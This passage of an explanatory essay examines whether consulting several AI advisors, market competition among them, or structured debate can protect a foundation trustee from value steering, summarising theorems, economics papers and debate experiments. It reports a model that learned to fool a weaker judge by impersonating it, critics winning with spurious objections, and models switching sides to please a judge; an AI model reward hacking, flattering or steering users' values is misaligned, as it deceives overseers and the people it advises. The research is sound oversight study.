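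For two of the four kinds of reason in the table below, people and models could choose several moral principles from a list. Machidon and colleagues measured the overlap as the number of principles that both chose, divided by the number that at least one chose. For the other two kinds, the figure is how often both gave the same reason.

| Reason given | Two people | Two leading models | A person and a model |
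|---|---|---|---|
| Principles behind everyday wrongs | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Principles behind duties and excuses | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| How an excuse bears on a duty | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Why someone deserves something | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

The last column also includes smaller, openly available models. In every row, leading models shared reasons with one another more than people did with one another, and people and models shared reasons least. People cited promise-keeping more often than any other principle for duties and excuses, but the models cited it much less often.

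Only five people took part in the human side of this comparison, all with a broadly Central European background, and three of them judged each question. A model's stated reasons may also differ from what produced its verdict, but they still matter because they are what the trustee reads.

Suppose the trustee and all five advisors give future people a weight of 60. The trustee chose it because the foundation's charter is a promise, while the advisors chose it because future people could be seriously harmed. If the board later amended the charter, the trustee's reason would justify a lower weight, but the advisors' reason would not. By then, the trustee may have read five versions of the argument from harm and stopped thinking of the charter as a promise. The advisors would have changed the trustee's values without changing the weight, so comparing weights would not have revealed the change.

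### Which value questions leave something to compare

On broad questions, such as whether a foundation should care more about people's welfare than about its own prestige, the trustee should expect the advisors to give almost the same answer. An advisor that favoured prestige would stand out, but the trustee would learn little more from five matching answers than from one.

The problem may be worse for questions about letting people decide for themselves. The trustee might ask whether grantees should be free to spend a small grant as they see fit. If the pattern that Mitic and colleagues found carries over, most advisors would lean towards conditions and safeguards, and a trustee who started out on the grantees' side would seem to be alone. Many people would share the trustee's view, so asking a few colleagues could reveal more than asking another advisor.

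Comparing advisors reveals many more differences on political questions and on hard choices between two good aims. For example, the trustee might ask whether to shelter families this winter or build flood defences for people living in 2150. But honest advisors would often disagree on these questions too, so disagreement would be weaker evidence of steering.

It isn't clear how much advisors would differ on the trustee's original question. Mitic and colleagues say their five values leave out effects on future generations, and Schwartz's ten values have no separate entry for future people. A developer's guidance is unlikely to give a number for how much future people matter, and the stress tests suggest that models disagree when their guidance doesn't give an answer. But the psychotherapy cases had no official answer either, and 16 models produced barely more variety on them than one model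 did. If models answer such questions using what they learned from the same web text, the five advisors could give nearly the same number even though no developer chose it.

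## Can advisors with different aims cancel out one another's steering?

Advisors with different aims might protect the trustee even if the trustee never works out which of them is steering. If one developer sells flood defences and another sells emergency shelters, each has a reason to tell the trustee what the other would rather leave out. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, advisors like these serve a person almost as well as a single advisor that wants exactly what the person wants.

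### A market of biased advisors

The model has one user and several advisors, and it treats each advisor and its developer as a single player. The user must choose an action, and the best choice depends on facts that the user doesn't fully know. Suppose the trustee can spend a grant either on flood defences for a town or on shelters for families this winter. The defences will do more good if the river rises; otherwise the shelters will. The advisors know whether it will rise, but they also care which option the trustee picks, and not necessarily for the trustee's reasons.

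The game has four steps:

1. Each advisor commits to a conversation rule, which fixes how it will reply at any point in any conversation. In practice, this means that a developer releases a model with fixed weights and safety filters.
2. The user learns the rules and works out the best way to question the advisors and act on their replies. For example, the user might ask all of them the same question and then show the most promising answer to the others for criticism.
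3. A particular case comes up, and the user and the advisors each see some of the evidence about it.
4. The user talks to each advisor separately, forms a belief about the facts and acts.

The advisors choose their rules knowing that the user will respond in this way. Collina and colleagues study the game's Nash equilibria, which are sets of rules where no advisor could get more of what it wants by changing only its own rule.

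Their main assumption is market alignment. Let u(a, y) be how much the user values action a when the facts are y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be how much advisor i values it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The market is aligned with error ε if there are weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every possible set of facts

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

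Some weighted average of the advisors' aims, plus a constant, stays within ε of the user's aims. No single advisor's aims have to be close to the user's, and the user doesn't need to know the weights. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults AI systems sponsored by different drug companies. Each system prefers better treatments, other things being equal, but also favours its sponsor's drugs. If every relevant company takes part, these extra preferences cancel out and the average matches the doctor's aim.

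### The guarantee and its proof

The first theorem guarantees the user an expected utility of at least U* − 2ε in every equilibrium, where U* is the utility the user could expect from one perfectly aligned advisor.

The theorem also requires that if any one advisor switched to the rule a perfectly aligned advisor would use, the user would act the same way no matter which advisor had switched. This holds if an advisor can share all its evidence, because the user would then pick the best action whichever advisor the evidence came from.

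To see why the theorem is true, suppose one advisor in any equilibrium switches to the perfectly helpful rule. The user could then ignore the other advisors, and so would get at least U*. The switch can't make that advisor better off, because the original rules were an equilibrium. The same is true of every other advisor, and the helpful outcome is the same whichever one switches. Since no advisor does better in the helpful outcome than in the equilibrium, no weighted average of their utilities is higher there. One of those averages is within ε of the user's own utility in each outcome, so the helpful outcome can be better for the user than the equilibrium by at most 2ε.

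A second theorem covers a less rational user, who keeps telling the advisors honestly how good each option looks and then chooses partly at random, favouring the better-looking options. If the user's and the advisors' evidence overlaps in a suitable way, this user also does nearly as well as possible, apart from 2ε and some errors that shrink very slowly as the conversation gets longer. With two options, by the formulas in the proof, it could take about 120 trillion rounds in the worst case to make the user's estimates accurate to within 0.1 at least 95 percent of the time. Real conversations may settle far sooner, but the proof offers little assurance about one of normal length.

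In the third result, the user tries all the advisors and then relies only on the most useful one. The guarantee of U* − 2ε then holds without the condition about who supplies the helpful answer. But the user has to be able to tell which advisor is most useful, and real developers may compete for approval rather than usefulness. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) found that optimising language models to win over customers, voters and social media audiences could make them more misaligned, even when they were instructed to stay truthful.

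An advisor with no competitors may help the user very little. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) studies a user who guesses the answers to several yes-or-no questions and a single advisor that wants as many "yes" guesses as possible. Yachbes and Tardos proved that when the advisor pursues its aim as well as it can, the user gets, on average, at most 1.5 times as many right answers as by guessing without advice. If the questions are unrelated to one another, the user gains nothing.

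### Opposed aims and shared aims

In the trustee's choice between defences and shelters, suppose the option's value to the trustee, u, is 0.6 for the right option and 0.4 for the wrong one. Let d be 0.3 if the trustee chooses the defences and 0 if the trustee chooses the shelters. Advisor A's utility is u + d, and advisor B's is u − d.

| | River rises: defences | River rises: shelters | River stays low: defences | River stays low: shelters |
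|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustee (u) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Advisor A (u + d) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Advisor B (u − d) | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Whatever the river does, advisor A favours the defences and advisor B favours the shelters. Neither is a good guide alone, but their average is exactly u, so ε is zero.

If the trustee gets no advice and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the river will rise, the defences are the better choice, with an expected utility of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Knowing the truth would raise this to 0.60. B would get 0.22 if both advisors stayed silent, but 0.42 if it revealed what it knows, because the trustee would then choose the shelters when the river stays low. Silence is therefore not an equilibrium, and by the theorem the trustee gets the full 0.60. If the trustee had initially leaned towards the shelters, A rather than B would have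 had a reason to speak up.

Now suppose both advisors want u + d. If they stay silent, the trustee picks the defences every time, which is what both advisors want most. Neither gains by speaking, and the trustee stays at 0.52. Adding more advisors with the same aim doesn't change this. The smallest possible ε is 0.15, because the constant c can absorb half of the 0.3. The theorem therefore guarantees only 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30, which is less than the trustee could get by ignoring all the advisors.

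There is also an honest equilibrium in which both advisors reveal everything, since neither can hide what the other has disclosed. But the theorem gives no reason to expect that equilibrium, and both advisors prefer the silent one. A smaller shared bias would do less harm. If d were 0.1, the advisors would still want the shelters when the river stays low, and they would gain by telling the trustee so.

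Opposed aims aren't enough to cancel out the advisors' steering if each advisor ignores the others. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, and a right verdict is worth 2 to the judge and a wrong one 1. The prosecutor values only convictions and the defence lawyer only acquittals, but their utilities add up exactly to the judge's. If each acts as though the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. The defence lawyer reports every innocent defendant as innocent, but also half of the guilty ones. The judge's expected payoff is then 5/3 out of a possible 2, the same as from convicting everyone without listening to either lawyer.

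A trustee who compares advisors may be in the judge's position. In the model, competition affects how developers build their advisors, before any conversation starts. If most customers consult only one advisor, developers have little reason to build for the few who compare several.

Serving many customers with the same model creates another problem. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to many users with different aims. A similar guarantee holds for every user if advisors can treat each one differently, but it can fail completely if one model has to treat everyone alike. In a simplified version of the paper's example, two developers serve the same two foundations. Each developer wants one foundation to choose well but cares twice as much that the other makes no grant. Informing one foundation would inform both,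 so both developers prefer to reveal nothing. Switching off an advisor's memory makes collusion harder, but it also brings the trustee closer to being treated like every other user.

### Do real models' aims average out to a person's?

Market alignment could arise because developers have opposed interests, as in the drug example, or because every developer aims for the user's values and misses in a random direction. Collina and colleagues prove that the average of enough advisors of the second kind will be close to the user's values, but the number needed can be large. With two options and two possible states of the river, their formula requires 254 advisors for 95 percent confidence that ε is at most 0.1. The errors must also be independent and average to zero, which is unlikely for models with similar training.

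Tests of the idea covered ethical judgments, film ratings and opinion polls. In the ethics test, a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, stood in for the person. It scored 1,000 scenarios from 0 (definitely wrong) to 100 (definitely right) under instructions to answer like an everyday person relying on gut feeling. The 100 advisors were the same model under 100 rewordings of those instructions. The best weighted combination of advisors had a mean squared error about 52 percent lower than the best single advisor's.

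For films, the target was the average rating from real viewers, and the advisors were 100 rewordings of an instruction to rate films like a typical viewer. The best weighted combination had an error about 75 percent lower than the best single advisor's. But a simple average of all the advisors did worse than the best single advisor, so a trustee who just averages the answers may miss most of the benefit. The researchers could find good weights because they had the viewers' ratings to fit them to, but nobody has comparable data on how much future people should count.

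Rewordings of one prompt are a poor substitute for separately trained advisors. In the ethics test, any bias in GPT-4.1 mini affected both the simulated person and the advisors, so it couldn't show up as an error when they were compared. The researchers also tried more distinct instructions, such as telling the model to answer as a utilitarian or a legal analyst, and got similar results.

The polling test used nine language models and real people's answers to four sets of questions. For each set, the researchers sampled 50 people and tried to reproduce each person's answers by combining the models' opinions. The best combination consistently came closer than the best single model, and the error generally fell as they added models. In the follow-up, Collina and colleagues used demographic groups instead of individuals and again found that adding models improved the fit, though some groups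 were harder to match.

These tests measured the average error over many questions, whereas ε is the largest error on any action in any circumstances. A combination could match a person well on a thousand everyday questions and still differ greatly from them on how much future people matter. The polling test also measured the models' answers, which might not reflect a developer's commercial interest in what users do.

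A weighted average of the advisors' aims, with no negative weights, always stays within the range of those aims. If autonomy matters less relative to safety in every advisor's aims than in the trustee's, the same is true of every such average. Mitic and colleagues found that none of 23 models put autonomy first, while many people did. This suggests that market alignment could fail for those people on questions about autonomy.

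Collina and colleagues also simulated small markets of up to six advisors with made-up or film-based preferences. The user always did at least as well as the theorem predicts, and adding a second advisor brought a significant gain in most cases. These results support the mathematics, but the simulated advisors and user behaved as the theory assumes.

### What economists found about biased experts

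Collina and colleagues assume that advisors commit to a rule before the conversation begins. They note that this assumption may become less realistic as AI systems remember more and adapt between sessions. Economists have also studied experts who make no such commitment and can claim whatever suits them, a setting they call cheap talk.

In *A model of expertise* (2001), the economists Krishna and Morgan studied a decision maker who consults two experts one after the other. They showed that consulting both never helps if the experts are biased in the same direction and always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. With opposite biases, a longer debate with rebuttal can even bring out all the information. The difference between opposed and shared aims therefore doesn't depend on the decision maker committing in advance to how they will use the advice.

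Battaglini (2002), in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, found that two experts can do much better when a question has more than one dimension, because the decision maker can then usually get all the information from them, however far their aims are from the decision maker's. An earlier draft (Battaglini, 1999) used the example of the US House of Representatives debating the Clean Air Act in 1977. The car industry was biased about the economic effects and environmentalists about the health benefits, yet together they gave the House a good deal of information.

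A decision maker can rely on each advisor on the dimension where that advisor has no reason to mislead. Suppose a trustee has to decide how to divide money between present and future people and between two regions. One advisor wants more for the future but doesn't care which region gets it. Another favours the northern region but doesn't care when the money is spent. The trustee can rely on the first about regions and the second about timing. This fails if both advisors are biased on the same dimension.

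The trustee originally asked for a single number from 0 to 100, so the question has only one dimension. In the draft, Battaglini shows that full honesty on a one-dimensional question can be an equilibrium, but that it breaks down if there is even a tiny chance that an expert has made a mistake. Splitting the question into parts might therefore help, provided the advisors have different biases on different parts.

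*Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017) found that more competition among experts can increase or reduce the information revealed, depending on what kinds of information each expert can provide. *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) showed that extra competition never makes the outcome less informative if there are no limits on what experts can provide. Each expert can then add anything to what the others have revealed but can't take any of it away.

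### When advice changes what the user wants

The theorem takes u as fixed before the conversations begin. Under that assumption, the advisors can change what the trustee believes about the river, but not how much the trustee cares about the people who will live beside it in 2150. Value steering changes u itself, so the theorem doesn't protect against it.

Successful steering even makes the market look better aligned. Suppose every advisor's aim is u + d, with d again worth 0.3 for the defences, and they persuade the trustee to care so much about future residents that the trustee's aim becomes u + d too. Because the aims now match perfectly, ε falls from 0.15 to zero. The trustee picks the defences whatever the river does, which loses nothing by the new standard but is worth 0.52 instead of 0.60 by the old one. Polling tests could mislead researchers in the same way, because if people's opinions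 drift towards those of the chatbots they use, combinations of chatbots will match those opinions better.

One reply is to define the user's utility by what they would endorse on reflection. The weight the trustee would reach after good reflection, v, is then an unknown fact, like the height of the river. An advisor that pushes the trustee away from v is giving misleading evidence about that fact, and the theorem does cover misleading evidence.

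Opposed pushes can cancel out under this reading. Suppose the trustee's loss from settling on a weight a is the square of its distance from v. One advisor wants the trustee to end up 20 points too high and the other 20 points too low. The average of their losses is

½[(a − v − 20)² + (a − v + 20)²] = (a − v)² + 400

The 400 is the same for every choice, so the constant c removes it and the advisors' aims average out exactly to the trustee's.

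But this works only because both advisors' targets move with v. If one advisor always wants 100 and the other always wants 0, their average target is 50 whatever the trustee would endorse, and changing the weights only picks a different fixed number. So combining two opposed ideologues isn't equivalent to having an advisor that wants the trustee to reach their own considered view.

The advisors also need evidence about v, which is a fact about this particular trustee. An advisor might know how people in general respond to arguments about future generations but have little idea where this trustee would end up.

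Treating v as a fact also demands a lot of the user. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that their results depend on the user drawing correct conclusions from what the advisors reveal. To do that for v, the trustee would need to know how likely an advisor is to argue for 65 when v is 40, which no track record can show.

The condition that it must not matter who supplies the helpful answer is also harder to meet. Flood data should have the same effect on the trustee whoever provides it, but the effect of a moral argument may depend on who makes it and what the trustee heard before. If equally careful reflection could lead to 40 or 65 depending on the order of the arguments, an advisor has no single v to report.

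With this reply, the mathematics still holds, but only on the assumption that the trustee can already recognise good evidence about their own considered values. A trustee who could do that reliably would have much less need to compare advisors.

### Gains for a group of advisors

Even with fixed values, an equilibrium guarantees only that no advisor can gain by changing course alone. Suppose two advisors want u + d and a third wants u − 2d. Their simple average is u, so ε is zero. In one equilibrium, the first two disclose everything about the river and the third stays silent. Neither of the first two can hide the facts alone, because the other would still disclose them. But if both went silent, the trustee would go back to picking the defences every time, and each would get 0.82 instead of 0.78. The third advisor would then have a reason to disclose the facts, but the trustee might have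 spent the grant before that advisor's developer released a new version.

When the aims average out exactly, no deal about the trustee's decision can benefit all three advisors, because if all three gained, the trustee would have to do better than the best possible outcome. A deal that also covered other customers could still benefit all three advisors.

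## Does it help to have advisors criticise one another?

A rival advisor might expose a misleading argument even if the trustee can't tell what each advisor's goals are. Researchers have studied this mostly through debate, which has made people somewhat more accurate on factual questions. There is much less evidence on value questions, and none of it shows whether people reach better views.

### How a debate works

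Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe the simplest version as a game:

1. Both advisors see the same question.
2. Each advisor states an answer, and they may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A person, whom researchers call the judge, reads the exchange and decides which advisor said the most that was true and useful.
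5. One advisor's win is the other's loss, and training rewards each for winning.

The procedure assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a story consistent with everything the judge can check, while the opponent only needs to find one inconsistency. Irving and colleagues treat the assumption as a claim to test in each setting.

Counting prime numbers is one example. Suppose one advisor claims there are 80,000 primes below a million, when there are really 78,498. It has to give separate counts for the lower and upper halves, and its opponent points to a half where the count is wrong. The advisors then split that half in the same way. After about 20 splits they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

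It also helps if the advisors can't change their answers. In a test by Irving and colleagues, a simple program shown six pixels of a handwritten digit identified the digit correctly 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing the pixels, the program was right 74.4 percent of the time if the liar could change its answer, and 88.9 percent if the liar had to name its false digit at the start.

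Irving and colleagues designed debate mainly for training. If training makes honesty the best way to win, an advisor can afterwards answer questions without a debate. The trustee can't train the advisors, but can tell two existing ones to argue for different weights and read what they write. The advisors may follow the instruction, but they gain nothing by winning.

### What is there to refute on a value question?

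Suppose one advisor argues for a weight of 70 by describing five cases where short-sighted spending hurt later generations. A rival arguing for 35 can show if any of these cases never happened. But if all five are true, the rival can only point to something the argument leaves out, such as that later generations will probably be richer. The trustee must then decide how much that matters, which is another value question.

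Debate can still help if the trustee is sure of some values and needs facts to apply them. In an example from Irving and colleagues, one advisor suggests a holiday in Alaska and the other suggests Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate corrects the facts without changing the traveller's preference for warm places. Similarly, a trustee who is sure that poorer people have a stronger claim could use a debate to find out whether future people are likely to be poorer.

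Debate between advisors doesn't work if they are trying to change the values the trustee would use to judge it. Irving and colleagues acknowledged that someone could trust debate to tell cats from dogs and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. They asked whether debate could correct moral views that were wrong to begin with. They suggested choosing a topic on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased, then testing whether longer debates change the bias.

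### Debates about facts

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single advisor argues for one answer, right or wrong. The judge can ask questions, and is in much the same position as a trustee who relies on one advisor. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debates between skilled humans helped people answer questions about a text that only the debaters could read, but debates conducted by GPT-4 did not.

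Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on people with strong opinions. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics to judge whether claims about the disease were true. Each person gave a verdict before and after three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant. The debaters and consultants could cite scientific sources. The researchers analysed 448 sessions of each kind. The consultant argued for the right answer in about half of its sessions.

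| Reader's earlier views | Correct before and after debate | Correct before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| Everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points among both mainstream readers and sceptics. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that it beat consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream readers and 4.7 among sceptics, but the 4.7-point gap isn't statistically significant. The gaps differ because consultancy made mainstream readers less accurate and sceptics more accurate.

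The same data show how much protection a second advisor can give. Among mainstream readers who started out with the right answer, about 60 percent switched to the wrong one when a consultant argued for it. Only about 13 percent switched in debates, where one advisor argued for the wrong answer and another argued against it.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) covers less familiar topics, such as nuclear fusion and 3D-printed organs, and reports judgments from 507 people in five experiments. In the main debate experiment, 92 people chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, as 19 people switched to the right answer and 4 switched away from it.

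A single advisor can make people more confident without making them more accurate. Among 80 people who questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, which is not a significant change, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Among those who read a debate, confidence rose from 58 to 68.

The comparison between the two groups is weaker than it looks. The people who read a debate started about 10 points below the other group, so they had more room to improve. They finished about 9 points above it, but chance could easily produce that gap in groups this small. Most of their improvement came from readers who started with a false general belief about the topic. Those readers' accuracy rose from 20 to 44 percent, so more than half still chose the wrong statement.

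### Panels of people and AI judges

A foundation usually has several trustees, and all of them could read the same debate. Carro and colleagues sorted 216 people who had read debates into groups of three and took each group's majority vote as its answer. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1 percent before the debates to 62.5 percent afterwards. When confident voters were given more weight, it rose from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. Both gains were about 19 points, compared with about 13 points for the same people judged individually.

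Group discussion did not measurably improve accuracy. In one of the experiments, 127 people, some of whom were also counted in the voting results, read a debate and then discussed it in small groups. Their accuracy was 63.0 percent before the discussion and 62.2 percent after. On questions of fact, a board might therefore do just as well if each trustee reads the debate and votes separately.

The trustees could also ask another AI to pick the winner, but Carro and colleagues found mixed results for AI judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 percent, though this could be chance. The stronger models probably knew many of the answers already, so debate had little to add.

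Enlarging a panel of AI judges from three to seven didn't reliably help either. The researchers instructed some judges on each panel to start from a true general belief and others from a false one. In panels of seven copies of one model, outnumbered judges with the true belief gave up a correct answer 16.5 percent of the time, while outnumbered judges with the false belief corrected a wrong one only 8.6 percent of the time. In panels that mixed different models, outnumbered judges gave up a correct answer 11.1 percent of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8 percent of the time. Mixing models may help correct answers spread, but the researchers also gave the mixed judges different personal backgrounds, so either change could explain the result.

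Other researchers have returned to debate's original purpose of training models. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model to solve mathematics problems while a weaker model judged its solutions. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting text that impersonated the judge, and its accuracy eventually fell. With a critic that was also trained, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent instead of 72.6 percent and stayed near its peak for much longer. But the researchers had to limit critics to 150 words, because long-winded critics won almost every time in early trials. In a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, solutions became more accurate but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues warn that results may differ for value judgments, because without an objective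 answer a judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive or flattering arguments.

### Debates about values

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) say their experiment, reported in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, is the only debate experiment that has used questions without correct answers. They started with 300 questions, mostly moral dilemmas. In one, a scientist learns that the military will probably use their invention for mass destruction and has to decide whether to keep working on it.

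Four models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) answered each question several times and in different wordings. The researchers kept the 145 questions on which every model stayed consistent, and treated those answers as the models' own views. This probably removed many of the hardest questions, possibly including the trustee's. The models then debated one another in pairs, with three turns each, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winner.

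Before some debates, a model read a description of the judge and then chose which side to argue. The researchers wrote the description to clash with the model's own view. For example, a model that put duty ahead of retribution might read that the judge was vindictive and inclined towards vigilante justice. All four models often switched to the side such a judge would favour, but they rarely abandoned their own view when they had no description.

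The models were told to win the judge over, and switching sides was a sensible way to do that, so this doesn't show that models flatter people who want plain advice. But if the trustee mentions leaning towards a high weight and lets two advisors pick their sides, both may argue for a high weight. The trustee can prevent this by assigning the sides.

All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own view. Carro and colleagues take this as evidence that lies are harder to defend. But they didn't measure the views of the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Models agree on many value questions, so the judge may simply have shared the debaters' opinions. Even if Carro and colleagues are right about the cause, the effect helps the trustee only if the view a model argues best for is also the better one.

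You can't tell which side a model favours from how well it argues each one. When GPT-5 compared arguments that the same model had written for and against its own view, it usually rated the arguments against that view as clearer, more relevant and better supported.

The judge mostly gave the same verdict each time a question came up, whichever models were debating. On average, its more common verdict on a question accounted for 84.5 percent of its verdicts when the debaters wrote at the same time, 85.9 percent when they took turns, and 77.7 percent with a single consultant. Random verdicts would have produced about 58, 61 and 64 percent respectively, rather than 50, because a small number of coin tosses rarely splits evenly.

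Carro and colleagues suggest that the judge's existing beliefs drove much of this consistency. That is plausible, but some of the questions also had an obvious answer, such as whether a personal trainer should claim certificates they don't have. The lower figure for consultancy is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that a lone advisor could change the judge's verdict more easily than one with an opponent. If people react the same way, debate would make it harder for one advisor to sway the trustee, but it could also make it harder to undo earlier steering.

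The debaters' skill still changed some verdicts. The model o3 won 80 percent of its debates against Gemini 2.0 Flash when they wrote at the same time, although each argued both sides of every question. If the judge had always favoured the same side of a question, each model would have won exactly half. A trustee could therefore have each advisor argue once for 35 and once for 70, to see whether the more convincing case depends on the number or on the advisor.

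Speaking order also affected which model won. When the models took turns, the second speaker could answer the first speaker's latest argument and had the last word. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the 290 debates. The trustee can remove this advantage by collecting both advisors' statements for a round before showing either advisor what the other wrote.

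Since the questions had no agreed answers, the experiment couldn't show whether debate improved the judge's verdicts. It also used no human judges, so it is only indirect evidence about how a debate would affect the trustee's values.

### When advisors discuss a dilemma until they agree

The trustee could also ask the advisors to reach a shared answer, with no winner. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, tried this with 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing the posts on which commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed the posts in pairs and chose from five verdicts, including that the writer was at fault and that nobody was. Each pair had up to four rounds to agree.

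In one format, both models answered at the same time and then read each other's reasons. Depending on the pair, they agreed immediately on 53 to 66 percent of posts and still disagreed after four rounds on 9 to 17 percent. Many of the later agreements came about because one model changed its verdict much more readily than the other. GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict on at most 3.1 percent of posts, while Claude and Gemini changed theirs on 28 to 41 percent.

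In another format, the models answered in turn. When Claude answered first and GPT-4.1 second, they agreed in the first round on nearly 90 percent of posts, compared with 66 percent when they answered at the same time. When GPT-4.1 answered first, they agreed in the first round on only about 40 percent. So GPT-4.1 usually accepted Claude's verdict if it saw it before answering, but hardly ever if it had already given its own. Claude's reasons were presumably about as good in both formats, so much of the agreement seems to come from the order of answering rather than the strength of the arguments.

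The models' stated values converged along with their verdicts. Another model labelled each explanation with up to five values from a list of 48. The overlap between two models' values rose by 30 to 60 percent when they began by disagreeing and ended in agreement, but by only 6 to 17 percent when they never agreed. Claude and Gemini often took up GPT-4.1's emphasis on personal freedom and boundaries, while GPT-4.1 most often adopted empathy.

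Discussion among advisors can hide one advisor's steering from a trustee who sees only the final answer. Suppose four advisors would answer around 40 if asked separately, and a fifth pushes for 70 and never gives way. After a discussion, all five might recommend 65 and give similar reasons, so the trustee would not see the gap that would have made them suspicious. The trustee can keep a record of that gap by writing down every advisor's answer before any of them reads the others'.

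When Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models to concentrate on convincing their opponents, the models changed their verdicts less often and agreed less often. A trustee who wants to see disagreement should therefore ask the advisors to argue rather than find a consensus. The researchers ran each experiment only once, and note that newer models, which reason at length before answering, may behave differently.

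### Arguments too complicated to refute

A debate can fail because an argument is too complicated for anyone to find its flaw. Suppose an advisor supports a weight of 85 with a forecast of the next two centuries that rests on 300 assumptions about population, growth and technology. A rival advisor is confident that the forecast is wrong but can't tell which assumptions are wrong. If each assumption is 99 percent likely to be right, an attack on any one of them will nearly always fail. Yet if the errors are independent, the chance that all 300 are right is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent.

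Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, note that such arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments. They propose giving the two advisors different jobs:

1. The prover breaks its main claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives each smaller claim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and argues that it is too high or too low.
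4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach something a person can judge.

The estimator doesn't have to find the flaw. It can give each of the 300 assumptions a probability of 99 percent, which gives the forecast a probability of about 5 percent. The prover then has to show that a particular probability is wrong, and the estimator wins if neither of them can find a mistake. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover with a similar amount of computation.

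Some sound arguments also lose. If each assumption were really 99.99 percent likely to be right, the forecast would be about 97 percent likely. But to defend the forecast, the prover would have to show that the estimator was wrong by less than one percentage point on each assumption. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions don't change much when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' first definition of stability led to an error in their main theorem, which they corrected in a version dated July 2026.

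The method also relies on a person to judge the smallest claims correctly. Evidence can often settle a claim about population growth. But if the claim is that people who are twice as rich deserve half as much help, the estimator can only predict whether the trustee would agree, and the trustee may have no settled view or may have picked one up from the advisors.

### Objections that neither advisor raises

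Debate can also fail when both advisors overlook the same thing. Suppose the foundation has promised a town that it will keep funding the local clinic, and a high weight for future people would mean breaking that promise. The trustee mentions the promise as background and asks two advisors to debate 35 against 70. Both argue only about who would benefit and who would suffer, and neither brings up the promise. The trustee could then weigh every argument correctly and still miss the most important one. This is plausible because Machidon and colleagues found that models cite promise-keeping much less often than people do.

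Training advisors to win could partly solve this problem. An advisor arguing for 35 gains by mentioning the promise if it expects this to sway the trustee, even if it doesn't care about promises itself. Competition can therefore bring out an objection that neither advisor cares about, provided at least one of them thinks of it. Existing advisors that are only told to argue may also search less hard for the winning objection than advisors trained to find it.

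A shared bias could weaken one side of the debate even if both advisors try equally hard. Carro's 2025 experiment suggests that models argue less persuasively against their own views. If all the trustee's advisors lean towards 65, the one assigned to argue for 35 will probably make the weaker case. The debate would look balanced to the trustee because each side gets equal space, but it would still favour the higher number.

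## Can the person reading the answers still be misled?

Even if two advisors have equally good arguments, the person reading them may side with one because of how it writes. Gefei Liu and colleagues at Brown University tested this in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, using detective stories with known culprits so they could tell when a reader had reached the wrong answer.

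### Debates with one side rewritten

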